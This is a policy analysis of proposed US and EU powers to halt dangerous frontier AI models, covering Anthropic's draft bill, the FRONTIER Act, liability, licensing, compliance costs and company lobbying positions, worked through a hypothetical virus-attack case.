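Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained it and published details on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The draft therefore seems not to cover a model that helps someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon, though the FRONTIER Act covers both.

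The bigger difference is that the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to stop the model, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Anthropic's draft would give independent evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO determines that the risk exists. If an evaluator found the weak virus filter in the first week of a two-month assessment, Anthropic's draft would apparently let the evaluator wait until the assessment was over to report it.

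Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second criticism is fair if the government can already use export controls or other broad powers, as it did against Anthropic in June, because the draft would remove those powers. But a company could reasonably answer that powers with no stated criteria are much worse than a law. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after some safety advocates described themselves as "viscerally angry".

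Amodei's plan, published the following month, would give the government a broader power, with no apparent need to show that a disaster was imminent.

| Proposal or law | What officials must find | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act bill | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three sources | A federal judge |
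| Homeland Security bill, 2026 | A system capable of "catastrophic harm" | Department of Homeland Security |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | For risk-reducing measures, a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | European Commission |

The Homeland Security bill has the broadest trigger. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the department could order systems to be shut down if it considered them capable of catastrophic harm. Many frontier models might be capable of such harm without their safeguards, so a test based on capability alone could let officials shut down well-protected models too.

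Rep. Lori Trahan returned to the subject in November 2026 and proposed corrective orders. An order to correct a specific weakness is better suited to a danger that is serious but not urgent. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary describe a fix only in an order that depends on an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU already has a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request.

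The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk without first finding a breach, if its own evaluation of a model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Its power to restrict or recall a model has no separate test of danger, only the general condition that the measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Before requesting any measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

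In the virus case, Article 93 could lead to a binding promise from the company to limit virology questions, without a dispute over whether it had broken a rule. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Article 93 has no 45-day or 90-day limit. It may also be slower, because the Commission must evaluate the model before it can require risk-reducing measures on this ground.

### Suing a careless developer before anyone is hurt

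Another approach is to make carelessness itself a violation. Stan reports that the duty of care in the Senate draft would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government can enforce that duty, it does not have to wait for a victim to sue. A developer could follow its own framework and still break the law by releasing a model with a filter that a careful company would have improved.

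American workplace law already contains a duty like this. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, even if no specific rule covers the hazard. Inspectors can cite an employer before anyone is injured, but they must show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. In the virus case, the testers' findings would help show that the hazard was recognised, and a competitor's better filter would help show that there was a feasible way to reduce it. If nobody in the industry knew how to build a better filter, the duty would have little effect.

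Under the Senate draft, a company could also go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, or who would run the safety tests. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not consider the bill until after the November election.

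#### How California narrowed SB 1047

California's legislature had the same argument in 2024 over SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their most expensive models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Early versions would have let the attorney general sue over a violation even if nobody had been hurt.

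Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July 2024, arguing that the science was too young for the state to enforce particular safety practices in advance, and that companies should instead face liability if their practices led to a catastrophe. The following month, legislators removed the attorney general's power to seek penalties for careless safety practices alone. In the final version, the state could seek penalties only for a violation that caused harm or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. It could still ask a court for an order against a violation.

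Before the amendment, the attorney general could have sought penalties in May over the weak filter in the virus case, if the state could show that the company had not taken reasonable care. Under the amended version, the state could have asked for a court order, but penalties would have depended on whether a judge thought an attack in November counted as imminent in May.

Newsom vetoed the narrowed bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The next year's SB 53 gave the state no duty of care to enforce and no power to stop a model.

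### Recalls and hazardous waste

Two older American laws let officials act on a danger without proving that anyone broke a rule. Since 1966, federal law has let the government order a carmaker to recall vehicles that contain a safety defect, even if they meet every federal safety standard. Carmakers start most recalls themselves, partly because the law requires them to report a defect once they identify it.

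In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), General Motors argued that its truck wheels were breaking because owners had overloaded their trucks, often with heavy campers. A federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures could prove a defect without proof of the engineering cause, and that failures from foreseeable misuse by owners counted too. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from answering every order by blaming the user.

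Recalls also work better for software than they did for wheels. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because of concerns about the safeguards in its Autopilot system, and fixed the problem by updating the cars' software over the internet. Tesla did not accept the regulator's analysis but made the update anyway. A developer that hosts its own model could replace a weak filter just as easily.

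But officials usually prove a defect by showing a pattern of failures, and they cannot wait for several pandemics. They would have to use near misses and laboratory test results instead, such as how often experts got past the filter.

Hazardous-waste law is closer to what AI would need. The Environmental Protection Agency can order a company to clean up waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, even if the company followed all the rules that applied when it buried the waste. Because of the word "may", the agency can act on a risk without proving that anyone will be harmed. If officials do nothing, private citizens can sue over the same kind of danger. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent, so the families in the virus case could not make the Secretary act or ask a judge to stop the model under section 8.

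### What "imminent" means

The attack in the virus case happens six months after the model's release. Whether the danger was imminent in May depends on whether "imminent" refers to the harm or the risk. If the harm must be about to happen, officials can act only when they know of an attacker who is close to success. By then, the model may already have given the attacker the advice they needed. If it is enough for the risk to be present, officials can act as soon as the model is available with a weak filter.

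The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which appears to fit the second view. The Supreme Court read the hazardous-waste law in much the same way in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). The threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later. The accounts of Anthropic's draft do not explain what "imminent" means. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a model that would "imminently risk" the deaths or damage, which a judge could read either way.

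A broad reading, which counts any present risk as imminent, would instead exclude almost nothing, because every capable model presents some risk of catastrophe at all times. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability, so one Secretary could treat a chance of one in 10,000 as material while the next insists on one in ten.

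Pesticide law has a more useful test of imminence. In an emergency, the government can suspend a pesticide while it goes through the slower process of banning the product. In a 1972 case brought by the Environmental Defense Fund, a federal appeals court said that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is likely during the year or two that the ordinary process would take. Imminence therefore depends on how long the ordinary process takes. The FRONTIER Act has an emergency power but no ordinary process for withdrawing a dangerous model, so a Secretary who thinks a danger is real but not urgent has no other way to act on it. Corrective orders or a duty of care could fill that gap, and Congress could then reserve the emergency power for urgent dangers.

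### When a halt is worth its cost

An order that stops a harmless model also does damage. Suppose that halting a widely used model for 45 days costs its developer and customers $5 billion. If the halt would prevent a disaster, it is worth ordering when the probability of the disaster is greater than C / H, where C is the cost of the halt and H is the harm the disaster would cause.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Chance at which a $5 billion halt breaks even |
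|---|---|
| $1 billion | None; even certain harm costs less than the halt |
| $20 billion | 25% |
| $100 billion | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% |

The thresholds in the bills are poorly suited to this calculation. They let officials act on a risk of slightly more than $1 billion in damage, which could never justify a halt that costs $5 billion, and they don't specify how likely a $1 trillion disaster has to be. Section 8 also doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the model's benefits, though an IVO must. A court might still require the Secretary to consider cost to some extent. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency acted unreasonably by ignoring cost when it decided to regulate power plants.

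In the virus case, the 200 deaths are a loss of $2 billion, so the table implies that a full halt would cost more than the attack even if officials were certain it would happen. Few officials would accept that conclusion, and they would rarely have to. For a danger of this size, the power to restrict part of a model is more useful than the power to switch it off. If limiting virology questions to vetted laboratories cost $20 million and prevented the attack, it would be worth doing whenever the probability of an attack was above 1%.

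The length of the halt matters almost as much. A 45-day halt that costs $5 billion costs about $111 million a day. If the company could fix the filter in a week, the halt would cost about $780 million, and a $1 trillion disaster would justify it at a probability of 0.08%. That is a strong reason for an order to specify exactly what the company must fix.

These figures assume that the order removes the danger. If half the risk remained because attackers could switch to a competitor's model, the 45-day halt would break even at 1% instead of 0.5%. Officials might then need to issue orders to several developers at once, which would cost much more.

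Rare but enormous harm can also justify acting on weak evidence. Suppose only one warning in 20 is correct, and a correct warning means a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Each warning still carries an expected harm of $5 billion, which equals the cost of the halt. But 19 of every 20 halts would stop a harmless model, and a Secretary who ordered them would probably lose the job before stopping a dangerous one. If the government had to prove that a disaster was more likely than not, it could not order any of these halts, because even a correct warning means only a 10% chance of disaster. The government should instead have to prove that the risk is above a stated level, which test results can help show.

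### The fear of arbitrary orders

When estimates are this uncertain, an official could use them to justify a decision made for other reasons. A Secretary of Commerce could delay a company that had criticised the president, or help a competitor that had donated to the president's campaign. US developers are so close in capability that a company could lose its lead during a 45-day delay, even if it won the hearing.

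The FRONTIER Act would limit this danger. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for each order, send it to Congress within three days and publish final orders with redactions. Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means," as Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it, for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to overturn an order that bypassed section 8. That would make it harder to repeat an episode like the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, though officials might still cite a different reason, such as espionage, and argue that section 8 did not apply.

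Protection is weakest at the start, because the Secretary issues the provisional order, chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, and no judge can examine the evidence until a final order exists. Hazardous-waste law has a similar bar on early lawsuits, which a federal appeals court upheld in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010). But under that law, a company can refuse to obey an order and make the agency prove its case in court, though the company risks large penalties if it loses. Section 8 does not seem to offer that option during the provisional stage.

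Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness, because the government must persuade a judge before it can stop anything. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but a judge with no technical staff might hesitate to shut down a product used by millions of people on the basis of classified tests and a disputed probability of harm.

Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately, but have the order lapse after about a week unless a judge found enough evidence to continue it. A mistaken or malicious order would then stop a company's model for days instead of weeks, and a dangerous model would not stay available while lawyers prepared the case.

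An official can also abuse the power by refusing to use it. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. A Secretary too friendly with a developer could therefore ignore an IVO's referral, and probably nobody could challenge that decision in court. Congress could require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days, explain any decision not to act, and send a copy to the relevant committees.

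## What each approach costs and gives a frontier developer

Few developers will receive an emergency order. Most of the burden of regulation comes from routine obligations such as writing reports, answering lawsuits and waiting for approval. Comparing two hypothetical companies shows how much this burden depends on a company's size.

The large company has $50 billion in annual revenue, releases three major models a year and could lose $100 billion before going bankrupt. The entrant has just trained its first model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. It takes in $100 million a year, loses $30 million a month and has $400 million in the bank. It has spent $600 million on AI.

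The entrant is small only compared with its rivals. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run a tenth as large costs tens of millions of euros. A company can also cross the threshold after pretraining, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pretraining becomes a frontier model if later training adds more than 10^25.

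### The price of disclosure

Several people have estimated what disclosure duties cost, though none of the figures come from company accounts. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked chatbots to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Rinehart opposed the bill. At that time it also required regular outside audits, so complying with the final law should take less work.

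The U.S. Commerce Department estimated that a proposed rule on quarterly reports about advanced models and computing clusters would take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies. Industry groups called this much too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Some official estimates of paperwork have been far too high, and others far too low.

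The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was stricter on general-purpose models than the rival proposals. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it assumed five extra staff for more than five months, an outside evaluation that the model fails once, and new documentation. The total was 0.07% of the model's expected cost of roughly €2 billion. If the model cost a quarter as much, the share would still be below 0.3%. Although The Future Society wanted stricter rules and Rinehart wanted looser ones, both estimated compliance costs that are small compared with the cost of training.

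For outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough prices "with very high uncertainty".

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost for one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rinehart, using chatbots | RAISE bill as of June 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| U.S. Commerce Department | Proposed quarterly reports | 333 hours a year, if 15 companies report |
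| The Future Society | European Parliament's draft AI Act | About €1.4 million per model |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A limited audit, lasting weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A deeper audit, lasting several months | $1 million or more |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Continuous auditing with specialised technical checks | Several million dollars a year |

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost. That share is plausible for a cheap system, because a fixed amount of paperwork takes up more of its budget, but it is a poor guide to the share for a model that costs hundreds of millions.

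Some official documents do not estimate what developers would spend. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected an earlier version of SB 53 to cost the state's Department of Justice about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, but gave no figure for companies. The EU's code of practice says only that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

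New York will charge large developers a share of its new office's costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes. If the office cost $2 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $400,000 a year.

A generous budget for the large company would be about $7 million a year, or a little over an hour's revenue. That would cover three model evaluations at The Future Society's price, a $1 million audit, New York's fee and 2,810 hours of staff time at $200 an hour. Much of this spending isn't new. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

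Without an exemption, the entrant would pay about $3.5 million for its one model, or 3.5% of its revenue. But its revenue is below the $500 million threshold in the three state laws, so it has only their lighter duties. If those take 500 hours, they cost $100,000.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to the entrant sooner. At its present rate of spending, the company will have spent $1 billion on AI within about a year, and it would then count as a large developer that needs an annual audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that outside reviews may be too expensive for smaller companies, because some of the cost is fixed however little the reviewer examines. Reviews also take up managers' time, which a start-up may find harder to spare than the fee.

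### Lawsuits that ruin one company and not the other

The figures below for strict liability and licensing are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose each company faces a 1% chance each year that its model contributes to the virus attack that kills 200 people and leads to a $2 billion claim. In the earlier example, the families had about a 24% chance of winning under negligence law and 49% under strict liability.

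The large company's expected damages would rise from $4.8 million to $9.8 million a year. The extra $5 million is less than its disclosure budget. If it lost the case, it would owe the families about two weeks' revenue.

The entrant cannot pay more than the $400 million it has, so strict liability would raise its expected damages by only $1 million a year. Losing in court would bankrupt the company, and the families would collect a fifth of what they were owed. But start-up investors already accept a high chance of losing everything. Strict liability adds about a quarter of a percentage point to that chance each year, which may not be enough to change how the entrant behaves.

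If insurance were compulsory, an insurer would have to charge each company at least $9.8 million a year to cover its expected payments on a $2 billion policy. That is about a tenth of the entrant's revenue and 0.02% of the large company's. The entrant would face an early, certain cost instead of a rare, ruinous one, and it might run out of money before it caused any harm.

A company could also have to reveal fewer secrets in court under strict liability than under negligence law. The families would no longer need to show that managers ignored a warning, so they would have less use for internal messages about the filter. They would still need records of the attacker's conversations to prove causation. If they also asked for punitive damages, the managers' conduct would matter again.

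### Waiting for permission

Suppose a licence requires 20 full-time staff, at $400,000 each a year, to prepare safety cases and answer officials' questions, plus $4 million a year of outside testing. The total of $12 million a year is 0.02% of the large company's revenue and 12% of the entrant's.

Delay could cost far more. If releasing a model a month earlier raises the large company's revenue by 1% for that month, as in the earlier example, a 60-day review would cost it about $83 million. Three reviews a year would cost $250 million, or 0.5% of revenue. It would lose less if its competitors had to wait too, and it could keep selling its older models. The entrant would spend $60 million in those 60 days, which is 15% of its cash, and investors might refuse to provide more until it had approval.

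In return, a licence can reassure customers, investors and insurers. It can also make a company's obligations clear, if the law contains clear criteria. Permission without criteria is much worse for a company, as Anthropic found in June 2026. The government's order covered only foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the affected models from everyone to avoid the risk of breaking it, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

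Licensing also requires developers to reveal the most, because officials or their testers may need access to the model without its safeguards. Every additional person with access is a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. It adds that reviewers may improve security by finding weaknesses.

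### The two companies compared

| | Disclosure law | Strict liability | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and fees per year | Large: about $7 million. Entrant: about $100,000 under the state laws | Little for either, unless they must insure; then at least $9.8 million each | About $12 million each |
| Delay to each release | Almost none | None required | Large: up to $83 million in lost sales. Entrant: $60 million of its cash |
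| Exposure to lawsuits | Large: fines, and broken promises as evidence. Entrant: no fines in California | Large: up to $100 billion. Entrant: up to $400 million | Ordinary claims for harm, unless the law protects approved models |
| Secrets revealed | Summaries, with redactions | What a court orders after harm | Detailed test results, and probably the model itself, to officials |
| Predictability | Good, except where a framework is vague | Poor until courts have decided more cases | Good with published criteria, poor without them |
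| Effect on rivals | Large rivals must keep their published promises | Companies with little to lose feel it least | Careless rivals cannot release first, but established companies have an advantage |

A new entrant does best under the disclosure laws. It can also learn from a large company's published framework which tests to run and what safeguards customers may expect, all developed at the large company's expense. The large company therefore has a commercial reason to keep its framework vague, even when the details would not help an attacker.

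With a fixed test, such as 1,000 hours of expert attack on a filter, a developer knows when it has complied. If it writes its own framework instead, it can switch to a better test, but it may have to argue with the attorney general over what the framework meant, as could have happened to OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

A large company can afford to comply with either fixed rules or a vague standard. A new entrant is probably better off with fixed rules, provided they are cheap to meet, because it has fewer lawyers and less influence over how officials interpret a vague standard.

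### One federal rule or several state rules

Because New York's law is similar to California's, large developers may find it easier to comply with both, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that some differences remain.

Suppose complying with the first state's law takes 2,810 hours, and each further state that uses the same template adds 10% of that. Complying in three states would take 3,372 hours, compared with 8,430 for three unrelated laws that each took 2,810 hours. At $200 an hour, the shared template would save a company about $1 million, though either total would be a negligible expense for the large company.

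A frontier developer should worry more that a single state can set the rules for the whole country. A Massachusetts proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. At the prices above, three limited assessments a year would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. If another state required approval before release, a company that launches its models nationwide might have to delay the launch everywhere.

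States can also interpret identical words differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a training run that fails and restarts should count twice towards a compute threshold, and whether compute used to generate synthetic training data should count at all. If California and New York gave different answers, the entrant's model could be a frontier model in one state but not the other. Companies might also adjust their training to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have to inspect how companies counted their compute.

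Trade groups claim much larger savings from a single federal rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed. Very few of them concerned catastrophic risk, so the estimate is poor evidence of what the three frontier laws cost.

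Congress may not give companies a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would keep more protective state laws in force. A federal minimum of this kind would reduce some of the variation companies face among weaker state laws, but Massachusetts could still require its evaluations.

### Why a careful company may want rules for its rivals

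Suppose the large company and an equally large rival can each add a safeguard that costs $10 million and delays a model by a month. If only the large company adds it, the company pays $10 million and could lose another $42 million in sales while its rival gets a head start. If a law requires both to add it, each pays $10 million and neither gets a head start. A company that planned to add the safeguard anyway is therefore up to $42 million better off with the law.

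In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores argued for the New York bill he co-wrote by saying that a race to market punishes companies for being reasonable. Senator Wiener's office similarly said that SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments into law and create "a level playing field".

The same arithmetic explains why critics suspect regulatory capture. If the large company already has the safeguard, a law requiring it costs that company nothing, while the entrant has to spend $10 million, a tenth of its annual revenue. The large company gains this advantage whether or not the safeguard prevents any harm.

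A version of the rule that is cheaper to comply with might work as well for small developers. The revenue thresholds in the state laws already address much of the concern about costs to start-ups.

### What the companies have asked for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five companies. Microsoft's position is from 2023, and the others are more recent.

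| Company | Before a release | Outside audits | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Yes, with safeguards such as assigning assessors at random | No preemption unless federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal |
| OpenAI | The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models; no position on blocking them | Yes, in every state law | State laws build towards a national standard |
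| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yes, at first on whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | A regulator would license models, and the data centres that train them | As part of licensing | Criticises the patchwork of rules |
| Meta | No review before release; companies would share partly trained models with the government | Not mentioned | Stresses cooperation with the federal government |

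Most of the companies' positions fit what the two-company comparison predicts. Disclosure costs a large developer little, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, including its audits. Google's plan would give it predictability without giving officials a general power to refuse. Licensing data centres would favour companies that already own approved ones, and Microsoft is one of the largest owners. Meta objects most to delay, which is the biggest burden a licence places on a large company.

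Anthropic's position fits a careful company that wants its rivals bound by the same rules. It scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of frameworks, so rules based on published frameworks should cost it less than most other developers. But it has not always asked for strong rules, and the backlash against its narrow draft bill put it on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

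Three assessments a year would cost OpenAI or Google less than an hour's revenue, so compliance costs do not explain why they split from Anthropic over the Massachusetts proposal. OpenAI and Google may be more concerned about secrets, delay, or an evaluator concluding that a model is too dangerous. An evaluator is less likely to reach that conclusion when checking whether a company followed its own process, as Google prefers.

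None of the five positions in the comparison includes a request for strict liability. OpenAI instead supported Illinois bill SB 3444 for a time, which included protection from lawsuits.

Industry associations have resisted even disclosure. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it. In Illinois, TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). These groups represent many companies that would gain nothing from rules for frontier developers and might fear that the rules will spread.

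Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms also lobbied against the RAISE Act in late 2025. They invest in companies like the entrant, so their opposition made sense if they expected the thresholds to fall. Opposition to the final law is harder to justify because it requires so little of small developers.

### Open weights and foreign competitors

A developer that gives away its weights earns nothing directly from the model, so it has no sales to cover the cost of compliance. The AI Alliance, an open-source group, argued in 2025 that the RAISE bill would lead providers of free models to bar New York companies from using them. The revenue threshold in the amended law has since weakened that objection, because a research laboratory with little income has few duties, though a large company that publishes weights has all of them.

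Strict liability is a much heavier burden for developers who release open weights. At the odds used above, the large company would expect to pay about $49 million in damages for a model it gives away, over the five-year liability period in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

Federal preemption could help some open-weight developers. A California law requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden that law, partly to spare start-ups and open-source developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

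American law can reach foreign developers that do business in the United States. A Chinese company that sells access to its model in California, for example, has customers and payments there that a court can reach. If a company only posts its weights online, Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host unapproved models. That would keep many businesses from using them, but people could still run the weights on their own computers.

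Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, as Pielemeier and colleagues note. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind. If every American release waits 60 days for approval, the lead that customers see falls to four months. It stays at four months with later releases, because each new model arrives two months late and the delays do not add up.

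The delays would add up if companies also had to wait before using a model to build the next one. Zuckerberg's warning is therefore more persuasive against limits on training and internal use than against a short review before release. In either case, officials would have to know how large the lead was, because a 60-day review would outlast a lead of only a month.
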